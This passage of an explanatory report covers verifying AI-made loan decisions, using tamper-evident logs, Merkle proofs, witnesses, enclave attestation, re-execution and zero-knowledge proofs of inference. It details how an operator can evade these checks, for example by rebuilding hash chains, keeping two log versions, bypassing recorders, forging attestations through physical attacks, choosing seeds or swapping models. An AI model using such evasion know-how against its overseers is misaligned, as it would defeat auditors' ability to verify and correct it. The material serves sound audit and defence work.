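Each hash depends on every entry before it. If someone edits decision 40,000, its hash changes, and so do the 60,000 hashes after it. The last hash, or *head*, therefore acts as a fingerprint of the whole log.

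But the bank holds the whole chain, so it can edit an entry and recalculate every later hash. Nakrani (2026) acknowledges this weakness in *AuditWeave*, which describes an open-source library that keeps such a chain for AI-assisted work. By the paper's timings, rebuilding a chain of 100,000 entries would take about four seconds. The library detected all 2,000 of the edits, deletions, insertions and reorderings that Nakrani tried, but none of those trials included rebuilding the rest of the chain.

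The bank can sign the head with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This stops a hacker without the private key from replacing the log, but the bank can still rebuild the chain and sign the new head. The signature also prevents the bank from disowning a head it has signed. If the regulator kept the signed head from 31 March, and the bank's log in June gives a different hash for that date, the regulator can prove that the log changed.

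An outside witness can collect these heads routinely. If the bank sends its head to the witness every midnight, it can still rewrite the current day's decisions, about 274 of them, but nothing earlier. If it sends the head every hour, it can rewrite only about 11. The witness also prevents the bank from cutting off the end of the log, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

### Merkle trees and their two proofs

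Chains are inconvenient for applicants. To check decision 40,000 against the head, an applicant would need the 60,000 later entries or at least their hashes, which come to 1.9 megabytes. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the check much shorter. For a log of four decisions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the bank builds the tree in three steps:

1. It hashes each decision to get A, B, C and D.
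2. It hashes them in pairs: AB = H(A ‖ B) and CD = H(C ‖ D).
3. It hashes the results together to get the root, H(AB ‖ CD), which serves as the head of the log.

An *inclusion proof* shows that a record is in the log. For decision *c*, it consists of the hashes D and AB. The applicant hashes their own record to get C, combines it with D to get CD, then combines AB with CD to get a root. If this matches the witness's root, the decision is in the log.

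Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. The bank's log has 100,000 decisions, fewer than 2^17 (131,072), so an applicant needs at most 17 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 544 bytes. If a lender had 10 million decisions, an applicant would need at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. The applicant also needs an exact copy of the record as the bank logged it, the record's position in the log, and the number of entries in the log. By reading the record, the applicant can check that the outcome and income are right, but not whether it names the right model.

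A *consistency proof* shows that a new version of the log extends the old one without changing it. Suppose the bank adds decisions *e* and *f* to the four above. The new root is H(old root ‖ EF), so the proof is the single hash EF. The witness combines EF with the old root and checks that the result matches the new root. If the bank had also altered *b*, they would not match. Most consistency proofs need more hashes, because the old log's length is rarely a power of two, but 18 are enough for a log of 100,000 decisions. The witness can therefore check a day's additions with at most 576 bytes of hashes, without reading any loan files.

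### Certificate Transparency as a precedent

Websites already use this method on a large scale. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate linking its name to its public key, signed by a company called a certificate authority. In 2011, browsers trusted many authorities, and almost any of them could issue a certificate for any site. That July, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not tell the public. The Google certificate remained usable until late August, when an Iranian user reported a browser warning. By then it had appeared in connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

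Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper specified in 2013, puts certificates in public logs built as Merkle trees. The authority issuing a certificate submits it to several logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include it, typically within 24 hours. Chrome and Safari have required these promises since 2018, and Firefox since 2025. Chrome requires two or three promises from logs run by at least two organisations, with the number depending on how long the certificate lasts.

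Website owners can search the logs for certificates issued for their sites without their request. In 2015 Google found that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec investigated and reported 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google checked that count against the logs and found more within a few minutes. Symantec then disclosed another 164 certificates, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains.

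Public logs do not help if nobody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for the address of one of Cloudflare's main services. The certificates were in the public logs, but nobody reported them until September 2025.

A log operator could also show different people different versions of the log. The bank could keep one log of 100,400 decisions for applicants and another of 100,000 for the auditor. Every applicant's inclusion proof and the auditor's consistency proofs would still work. The applicants and the auditor would notice only if they compared roots. Engineers proposed that browsers compare the roots they had seen, but the major browsers never adopted the idea.

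Witnesses can do the comparison instead, if enough of them are honest. Suppose there are *n* witnesses, *m* of them would help the bank lie, and people accept a root only if *k* witnesses have signed it. To get two conflicting roots accepted, the bank needs *k* − *m* honest witnesses for each, and an honest witness will sign only one. The bank therefore fails if

*k* > (*n* + *m*) / 2

If one of five witnesses is dishonest, people should require four signatures on each root. If they required only three, the bank could get two conflicting roots signed, each by two honest witnesses and the dishonest one. But requiring four means the bank cannot publish a new root when two witnesses are offline.

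### Logs built for AI systems

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes RuntimeGuard-AI, which records the decisions of a policy check, a program that allows or blocks requests to an AI system. RuntimeGuard-AI gives the caller a signed receipt for each decision. The receipt shows whether the record had reached permanent storage when the receipt was issued, because a record held only in memory would be lost in a crash. Beshane rebuilt the system after finding that the released software did not reproduce the performance claimed for an earlier version.

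*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that groups an agent's actions into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch, and publishes the linked roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. Each entry records what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, whether a person approved, what actually ran and what changed. At the bank, such entries could show whether the model or an employee refused an applicant, which test applications cannot reveal. The researchers recommend that the approver sign the specific action, because the software could write anyone's name in the approval field.

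| System | Time to record one event | Who outside the operator holds a fingerprint? | Admitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | 22 microseconds | Nobody | Whoever controls the storage can rebuild the chain |
| RuntimeGuard-AI | 142 microseconds, or 16 milliseconds if it waits for permanent storage | Callers, if they keep their receipts | The operator can drop recent records or keep two versions |
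| Agent Flight Recorder | 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging | A public blockchain | Actions that bypass the recorder leave no trace |

The timings come from different computers and tests, so they do not show which system is fastest. Even the slowest would be fast enough for the bank, which decides one application about every five minutes. When RuntimeGuard-AI waited for permanent storage, it handled about 242 requests a second, so it could record a year of the bank's decisions in about seven minutes. A company whose agents take thousands of actions a second would have to accept some risk of losing records or divide the work among several logs.

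Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder mostly on simulated activity, altering a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone did not detect when the final event was edited or deleted, because no later event depended on its hash. Adding the Merkle tree made these changes detectable. Neither the chain nor the tree could detect a second version of the log, but comparing that version with the published roots detected it every time.

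The researchers project that publishing the roots for 100,000 events, in batches of 100, would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. The bank would take almost nine hours to fill a batch of 100, and could rewrite the entries until it published the root. Batches of ten would cut that time to under an hour but raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23. An operator can also delay publication, so someone has to watch for late roots.

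The bank probably does not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider one worthwhile mainly when the parties have not agreed in advance on a neutral record-keeper, and in this case a regulator could name the witnesses.

### Whether the 2026 attacks affect these logs

AI systems found several weaknesses in cryptography in 2026, but none of the announced weaknesses was in SHA-256. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. None of the three AI logging systems signs with HAWK. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) noted that the AES attack covers seven of the full cipher's ten rounds of scrambling, and judged it no threat to AES.

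The signatures are less certain. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) also told operators of sensitive government systems to find and remove certain algorithms, but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

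The companies did not name the algorithms. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, named none in its statement of 3 December either. Outsiders have therefore been trying to infer them from the NSA's list. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many signature schemes use, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. That would affect Ed25519, which RuntimeGuard-AI uses, and P-256, which is common in Certificate Transparency. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less confident, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified the alternatives it now recommends.

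Even if Valsorda is right, the bank could not change old entries without changing their hashes. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves for a similar design that producing two different logs with the same head requires breaking the hash function, even if the signatures are no longer secure. A regulator that kept its own copy of the head could therefore detect a change.

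If signatures could be forged, the bank could also claim that someone else had forged an applicant's receipt, or forge a witness's signature on a false root and show it to an auditor who did not ask the witness directly. Witnesses should therefore keep the roots themselves, answer auditors directly, and sign old roots again with a post-quantum scheme before forgery becomes practical. A signature takes 2,420 bytes with the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the new standards, compared with 64 bytes for Ed25519. An applicant's proof and one signature would grow from 608 bytes to 2,964, which is still small.

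### Finding what was never logged

An unaltered log can still be false from the start, like the protected records in the experiment by Dai and colleagues. It can also be incomplete, and Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. If the bank never logs its 400 improper refusals, every hash and signature in the log will still be valid.

One remedy is to record each decision before it takes effect. The bank's software would send a letter only after the log had returned a receipt. A crash could then stop a letter from being sent, but it could not leave a sent letter unrecorded. The safeguard fails if some decisions go through other software, such as a separate telephone system. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recording software in protected hardware that can prove which program it loaded. This would make the recording software harder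 to bypass, but not impossible.

Certificate Transparency has a stronger safeguard. Browsers reject certificates that lack the logs' promises, so an authority gains little by issuing an unlogged one. The bank could discourage unlogged approvals in a similar way by having its payment system release money only with a valid receipt. But a refusal requires no payment, so it takes effect even if it was never logged. To discourage unlogged refusals, the law could presume that any refusal without a receipt was improper.

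The bank could also give every applicant a numbered receipt. It should issue the receipt when the application arrives, before it knows which decisions it might want to hide. The receipt would be a signed promise that the log will contain an outcome under that number by a certain date. If none appears, the applicant can prove that the bank broke its promise. One receipt numbered above 100,000 would also contradict a log of only 100,000 applications. If the bank gave two people the same number to hide an omission, at most one of them would find their own record under it.

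Receipts work only if people check them. A consumer group could offer an app that checks each receipt automatically and reports failures to the regulator, so applicants would not need to suspect anything. Even if only 1% of applicants used the app, they would very probably include at least one of the 400 omitted applicants. The bank could still withhold receipts from some people, so applicants need to know they should get one.

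An auditor can find people who never received a receipt by comparing the log with outside records, such as a credit bureau's. This comparison is stronger with a witnessed log because the bank has already committed to its entries. The auditor should get the root from the witness before telling the bank which outside records the audit will use. If the bank then adds the missing decisions, they will appear as late additions.

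For the bank, receipts are probably the most useful of these remedies, because any one omitted applicant could expose the omission. Outside records are a good backup when applicants have no receipt or never check it. An AI agent working inside a company may have no applicants and leave few outside records, so its auditor has to rely mainly on a record made before each action, which makes any way around the recorder much more serious.

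### Erasing personal data

EU data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, and forbids organisations to keep it for longer than necessary. The right does not apply while the bank has a legal duty to keep the data or needs it for legal claims. Once those reasons end, the bank may have to delete the data, but deleting an entry from an ordinary hash chain would look like tampering.

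The bank can avoid the conflict by keeping personal data out of the log. It stores each loan file separately, joins a long random number to it, and puts only the hash of the result in the log. To erase an applicant's data, it deletes the file and the random number but leaves the hash, so everyone else's proofs still work. The random number is needed because loan records are easy to guess. If someone knew everything about an applicant except whether the loan was approved and which of 1,000 income figures they had given, then without the random number they could hash all 2,000 possibilities and find the match. Beshane warns that hashing does not keep such predictable data secret.

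Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the files instead, so that destroying a file's key makes the file unreadable. But it calculates each file's key from a key for the whole batch, and each batch key from a master key. If the bank deleted one applicant's key but kept the master key, it could recreate the deleted key. Giving every file its own random key would prevent this. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys always satisfies the law, since the remaining data might be traceable to a person.

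Erasure also gives a dishonest operator an excuse to destroy evidence. The bank could delete the files behind 50 improper refusals and claim that the applicants had asked it to. To prevent this, the bank should record each erasure in a new log entry that includes a hash of the applicant's signed request, and the regulator could keep the requests for a limited time. The bank might also lose files, so a second organisation could store copies encrypted so that it cannot read them.

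Because the hashes remain, an auditor can count the erased files and calculate how much they could change the bank's overall refusal rate. If the bank has erased 500 of its 100,000 files and refused 30% of the remaining applicants, the overall rate must be between 29.85% and 30.35%. If it has erased 10,000, the range is 27% to 37%.

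## Checking which model produced an output

A tamper-evident log can protect an entry that names the audited model, but the bank's software writes that name, so the log can't show that the model made the decision. Statistical tests from outside catch some substitutions but work poorly on yes-or-no decisions by a private model. Stronger evidence can come from a chip that signs a statement of what it ran, from running the same application through the model again, or from a mathematical proof of the calculation.

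### Statements signed by a chip

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or changing its contents. When an enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a private key meant never to leave the hardware. This signed statement is called an attestation. Anyone can check the signature against the chip maker's public key, then compare the hash with that of software they have inspected.

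Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used attestation to connect an audit to the model's later use:

1. An enclave starts from a published software image, creates an encryption key, and issues an attestation covering both. The developer and the auditor check it before they send anything.
2. The developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions, so that only the enclave can read them. Neither side sees the other's secrets.
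3. The enclave hashes the model, code and questions, runs the test, and publishes an attestation in a public log. The attestation ties the three hashes to the test score.
4. When a customer connects later, a new enclave loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the one in the log.
5. The customer receives each answer with an attestation that links the question, the answer, the model and the score. If the answer is bad, the customer can take this evidence to a regulator.

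At the bank, every loan decision would come with such an attestation. If an older model had made some of the decisions, the bank would have no valid attestation for them.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no graphics chips. Schnabl and colleagues used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, and measured its speed in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

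| Set-up | Tokens a second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Graphics chip, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the model by only 10% with the same number of cores, but it doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the 48-fold cost difference between the enclave and the graphics chip came from using ordinary processors.

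Even this prototype might be fast enough for the bank. If the model wrote 100 tokens of reasoning for each of 100,000 applications, one enclave would take about 63 days and cost $580, compared with 14 hours and $12 on the graphics chip. These figures leave out the time needed to read the applications. A conventional credit-scoring model is much smaller than a language model and would need far less computing.

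Compression is a more serious problem than cost. The compressed model in the enclave correctly answered 51.4% of a set of general-knowledge questions, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the graphics chip. The protocol lets a developer compress a model inside an enclave and obtain an attestation that the small version came from the large one, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. The auditor should therefore test the exact version that decides the loans.

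Newer hardware has removed much of the speed penalty of running a model in a protected mode. In 2024 Phala, a company that sells protected computing, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most language-model requests when Nvidia's H100 graphics chip ran in this mode. Schnabl and colleagues noted that such protection did not yet extend across several graphics chips, which the largest models need. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts the links between chips, and Nvidia advertises nearly the same speed with protection on.

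#### A system in public use

Apple has used attestation since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple lists the servers' software in a public log that it can add to but not alter, and publishes the software images for researchers to examine. Before a phone sends a request, it checks that the server's attestation matches software in the log. If Apple secretly installed different software on some servers, phones should reject them.

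But Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so Apple's own hardware produces the signature that protects users from Apple. Researchers can find faults in the published software, but they still have to trust Apple's account of the chip. The bank's auditor would be in a better position, because the bank does not make its own processors.

#### Physical attacks

Attestation is reliable only if the chip's signing key stays secret. In October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that place a small device between a processor and its memory. TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from a machine with Intel processors, which let the researchers forge attestations. The attack also undermined the protection of Nvidia's graphics chips.

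Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand an attacker with physical access. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia likewise leaves sophisticated physical attacks out of the H100's protection. This limit is reasonable for a company that rents a server and mainly fears hackers, but not for an auditor who distrusts the server's owner. If the bank keeps the machine in its own building, it has the physical access these attacks require.

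The auditor could require the bank to use servers in a data centre run by someone else, so that the bank would need an accomplice to tamper with them. It could also seal the servers, as nuclear inspectors seal containers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on chips from several makers, so that people can rely on whichever maker they trust. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, because breaking one chip is enough to expose the model. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of breaking each of two chips, the chance of breaking both, and so forging both attestations, is 0.25%, but the chance of breaking at least one is 9.75%.

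The suspected weakness in elliptic curves could also affect Intel's attestations, whose signatures are based on P-256, one of the curves in question. Someone who could forge those signatures could fake an attestation without touching the machine.

### Running the model again

An auditor with a copy of the model can run an application through it again and compare the result with the bank's decision. This is called re-execution, and unlike attestation, it doesn't depend on the bank's hardware, because the auditor can use their own.

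Rerunning real decisions on the auditor's copy of the model also exposes a bank that supplied the wrong copy, because the results will not match. The auditor has to take the original decisions from applicants' letters or a witnessed log. If the bank could choose the records afterwards, it could run old applications through the audited model and hand over those results instead.

#### Why the same input can give different outputs

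Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of the calculations can change the answer. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 4 to 1,000 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A language model performs billions of such additions. Their order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many other requests the server is handling. The resulting rounding differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times, always chose the most likely token, and still produced 80 different answers.

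The auditor can keep one difference from changing the rest of the answer by giving its copy of the model the application and the bank's answer together. The copy then calculates what it would have written at each position, given the bank's text up to that point. This is also faster than writing a new answer, because the chip can process all the tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times.

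#### Comparing the model's internal values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that compares numbers from inside the model. Every 32 tokens, the operator finds the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer and packs them into 258 bytes. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. The auditor recalculates the same values from its own copy of the model, and has to decide how much difference to tolerate.

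The computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a set of more precise digits. With the usual 16-bit numbers, the answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits of the remaining values differ too much on average.

| What changed | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the hardware or software | At most 28 |
| Someone added hidden instructions to the prompt | At least 67 |
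| A different model | At least 125 |

The method made no mistakes in these tests, but Ong and colleagues set the limits after studying errors from the same experiments, so the perfect score is weaker evidence of the method's accuracy. They used 400 prompts to test different hardware. Even if 400 honest answers all passed, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.75%, or 750 false alarms among the bank's 100,000 decisions.

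At 100 tokens per application, the records for a year of decisions would take up about 81 megabytes, compared with 82 gigabytes for storing the whole internal layer of an 8-billion-weight model.

Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator can get round this method by writing the answer with a cheap model, then passing it through the advertised model to obtain the right internal values. The operator still has to run the advertised model once, but avoids the slower process of generating the answer with it. They also warn that the method may not reliably distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit calculations or detect a small amount of extra training. A bank that slightly retrained its model after the audit might therefore pass the check.

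#### Fixing the random choices

Karvonen and colleagues closed the gap by checking how the model chose each token. A language model gives every possible token a score, and the software usually adds random noise to the scores before picking the highest. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. An auditor who knows the seed can recreate the noise and predict the choice.

Suppose that, after adding the noise, the auditor's copy scores "approve" at 2.4, "refuse" at 2.3 and "refer" at 0.7. If the bank's record has "approve", the difference is zero. If it has "refuse", the difference is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it has "refer", the difference is 1.7, which is much harder to explain. The auditor averages these differences over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs on different hardware. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens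 matched exactly.

The tests used three models and about a million tokens from each of nine set-ups. For a model compressed to 4 bits, 300 tokens were enough to separate altered from honest runs almost perfectly at detection thresholds with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model, allowing for different hardware made the smallest changes hard to detect.

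These results assume that the operator alters every answer. If it alters only a tenth of them, the average difference is a tenth as large, so the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many tokens, or 30,000 instead of 300. At 100 tokens per decision, that is 300 decisions. If the bank used a different model for only 1% of applications, the auditor would need about 30,000 decisions. Methods that look for rare, large differences instead of averages should need fewer.

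Identifying which decisions came from another model is harder still. Suppose an older model made 400 of the 100,000 decisions, and a test flagged all 400 but also 1% of the rest. It would raise 996 false alarms, so only 29% of the flagged decisions would have come from the older model. A re-run is therefore stronger evidence that the bank is substituting models in general than that it did so for a particular applicant.

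The bank must not choose the seed either. If the model had a 10% chance of refusing an applicant, a bank that tried 20 seeds would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting at least one refusal. It could then keep that seed, and the auditor's re-run would confirm the decision. The applicant or a witness could supply the seed instead, or the bank could switch off the random noise.

#### Removing the tolerance

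Any tolerance lets a dishonest operator manipulate some outputs. If correct runs of the model on different hardware could either approve or refuse a borderline applicant, the bank could pick the answer it preferred. Engineers can prevent this by writing software that always adds numbers in the same order, but then the auditor and the bank need the same type of chip and the same software.

Cankaya (2026), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found a way to relax this condition. Cankaya used software to predict the exact outputs of language models on four types of Nvidia chip, including the A100 and H100, without changing the programs that ran the models. If this works for the bank's system, the auditor can require an exact match instead of allowing a tolerance. The bank would have to record which chip and software it used for each decision.

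Conventional credit-scoring models are easier to check because they are usually small and involve no random choices. The auditor can often repeat all 100,000 decisions and investigate every difference.

#### Who holds the weights

Re-execution requires the model's weights, so anyone can check a service that runs an openly published model, but only someone with access to the weights can check a private one. The auditor could run the bank's model on the bank's premises, but would then need to confirm that the bank's computer was doing what it appeared to do.

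*IMMACULATE* (2026) combines re-execution with attestation to avoid this problem. An enclave reruns selected requests with more precise arithmetic and measures how far the original answers are from the results. The model can stay with the operator, and the attestation shows that the enclave ran the agreed check. The experiments covered heavy compression and swapping a large model for a smaller one from the same family, such as using an 8-billion-weight Llama in place of a 70-billion-weight one. Physical attacks on the enclave remain a risk.

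Re-execution can catch honest mistakes too. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. Some users who wrote in English received answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic was running the right model, so checking only the model's identity would have missed the problem.

### Proving the calculation

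A zero-knowledge proof lets the bank show that the audited model produced a decision without giving the auditor the model or access to the chip that ran it. The process has four steps:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to the audited model's weights, usually the root of a Merkle tree, so that it cannot change them later.
2. It runs the model on an application and commits to the intermediate results.
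3. It produces a proof that every step followed from the one before, starting with the committed weights and the application and ending with the decision.
4. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment, the application and the decision.

#### How a short check can cover a long calculation

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying weights by inputs and adding the results. Many proof systems check these sums with a method called sumcheck. For example, a step with weights 2 and 5 and inputs 3 and 4 should produce 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26.

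The line 2 + 3*t* gives the two weights when *t* is 0 and 1, and the line 3 + *t* gives the two inputs. Multiplying the lines gives

*g*(*t*) = (2 + 3*t*)(3 + *t*) = 6 + 11*t* + 3*t*²

The bank sends this formula. The auditor checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 6 + 20 = 26, then picks a random value of *t*, such as 10. The formula gives 416. The two lines give 32 and 13, and 32 × 13 is also 416, so the claim passes.

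If the bank claimed the total was 27, it would have to send a different formula, such as 6 + 12*t* + 3*t*². At *t* = 10 this gives 426, and the check fails. Two different formulas of this kind can agree at no more than two values of *t*. If the auditor picks from about 2^124 values, the bank's chance of passing the check with a false total is at most 2 in 2^124.

Each round of the method halves the number of terms, so a sum with a million terms takes about 20 rounds, though with only two products it would be quicker to do the sum directly. The commitment lets the bank prove the value 32 without revealing either weight. The bank can also take its random numbers from a hash of what it has already committed to, so the auditor does not need to be present. For steps that are not simple sums, such as turning scores into probabilities, the bank proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed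 table.

#### The state of the art in late 2026

Until recently, these proofs were too slow for most language models. In 2024, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer this way would take about 18 days.

Newer systems are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on 2 November. Anthropic suggests it could help users detect a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who tampers with the answers. FlashProve runs Llama 4 Maverick, the largest model in the recent systems compared here, which has about 400 billion weights and uses 16 billion of them for each token.

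*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves a whole answer at once, including the model's random choices and where it stopped. Proving 4,096 tokens from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents, and an ordinary processor core can check the proof in 19 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also lists results that the start-up Attestable published in August, though noze describes them as early-stage figures from a single chip.

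| System | Model | Tokens proved a second | Size of one proof | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 111, in batches | 18.8 MB | Checks one token per proof by default |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 44 | 141 MB | Does not hide the weights |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 | 5 to 8 MB | Outsiders could not repeat the tests |

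The speeds come from different models, chips and kinds of proof, so they can't be used to rank the systems. A single FlashProve proof takes longer than the batch speed suggests. *Maverick* (2026), which describes a competing method, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove the next token after a 1,024-token prompt, and that checking the proof takes about 21 seconds.

If the bank's model answers only "approve" or "refuse", checking one token per decision might be enough. If each application were 1,024 tokens long, one H100 at the batch speed could prove all 100,000 decisions in about 11 days, and the proofs would fill 1.9 terabytes. If the auditor asked for 299 random decisions instead, the bank could prove them one at a time in about five hours. The bank would have to commit to all its decisions before learning which the auditor had chosen.

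If the model writes out its reasoning before deciding, proving one token is not enough. The bank could insert reasoning from another model that led to a refusal, then prove that "refuse" was the model's top choice for the next word. FlashProve can optionally check every token, but the standard is looser than requiring each to be the model's top choice. Sable avoids this gap by proving the whole answer.

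Sable's proofs also gradually reveal the weights of a private model. Each proof reveals a few numbers calculated from the weights, like the 32 in the example above. One such number does not reveal the weights 2 and 5, but a second would, because two points determine a line. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a private model completely. A bank that proved every decision would reach that number in about ten weeks. Solberg therefore recommends the current version for openly published models.

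#### What the proof is about

Proofs work with whole numbers, but language models normally use rounded decimals. FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the original model with a whole-number version and prove what that version did. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, the two versions of the 32-billion-weight model gave the highest probability to the same next token 86.3% of the time. On standard exams, the whole-number versions of two newer models scored within about 1.7 percentage points of the originals. The bank would have to use the whole-number version for real decisions, and the auditor would have to test it. If the bank ran proofs on one version but used the other for decisions, it would reopen the deployment integrity gap that Scaramuzza and colleagues described.

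In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by proving models in the number formats that companies already use. The results so far are for much smaller models, and a full run for one with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds. Song has also not finished the mathematical argument that one version of the method reveals nothing about the model.

Solberg's proofs still take 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself, and FlashProve's take 70 to 95 times as long, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A company that answers millions of questions a day could not produce a proof for every answer, but a lender that makes 100,000 decisions a year might be able to produce one for every decision.

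The auditor no longer has to trust a chip maker, but must trust the cryptography and the software that checks the proofs. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical argument, to prove that FlashProve's method is sound. They tested the programs that carry it out but did not prove them correct, so those could still contain errors. FlashProve and Sable build their commitments from hash functions, not elliptic curves, so the suspected weakness in those curves should not affect them.

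#### A cheaper check during the conversation

*Maverick* avoids most of the cost by having the customer's computer check the work as it happens. The server does the large multiplications, in which it multiplies a table of weights *W* by a list of inputs *x* and returns the answer *y*. The customer has a secret list of random numbers *r* and has already calculated *rW*. It then checks whether

*r* · *y* = (*rW*) · *x*

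The right-hand side needs only two short lists, so the customer avoids the large multiplication. If the customer keeps *r* secret from the server, a wrong *y* is very unlikely to pass. For Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 gigabytes, the customer stores only 3.3 gigabytes, and the server does no extra work.

This would suit a bank that wants to check its own model supplier. It is less useful to an auditor who arrives months later, because the customer has to be connected when the model runs. Someone with access to the weights must also calculate *rW* beforehand. If the supplier did this calculation and learned *r*, it could fake the answers.

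### Choosing a method for the bank

| | Attestation | Re-execution | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | Little on recent graphics chips | Little for the bank; the auditor repeats each decision it checks | About 40 to 95 times the original calculation |
| Who needs the weights | Only the bank | The auditor, or an enclave | Only the bank, if the proof hides them |
| What the auditor still has to trust | The chip maker, and whoever can reach the machine | Its own copy and the chosen tolerance | The cryptography and the checking software |
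| What could still mislead the auditor | A forged signature | A small change within the tolerance | A proof about a version that customers do not use |
| Present state | In public use | Ready for openly published models | Working prototypes |

The bank could combine methods by attesting all 100,000 decisions and letting the auditor re-run 299 chosen at random. If the bank had forged the attestations for 1% of decisions, and re-running a decision reliably exposed a forgery, the auditor would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the re-runs if the bank refused to share its model. Scaramuzza and colleagues similarly recommend full proofs mainly for audits on demand, where the auditor needs strong evidence about a limited number of results.

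A more powerful operator would be harder to check. A state, for example, could have the equipment and time to physically attack its own chips, and might not let a foreign auditor copy its models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use. Fifteen could already draw on some commercial technology, but none was rated adequate against a highly capable state that ran the system itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, though a second rater gave the same rating to five of the seven methods they both examined.

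### When the right model gives the wrong decision

Suppose the bank proves beyond doubt that the audited model processed every application. An applicant may still have grounds for complaint.

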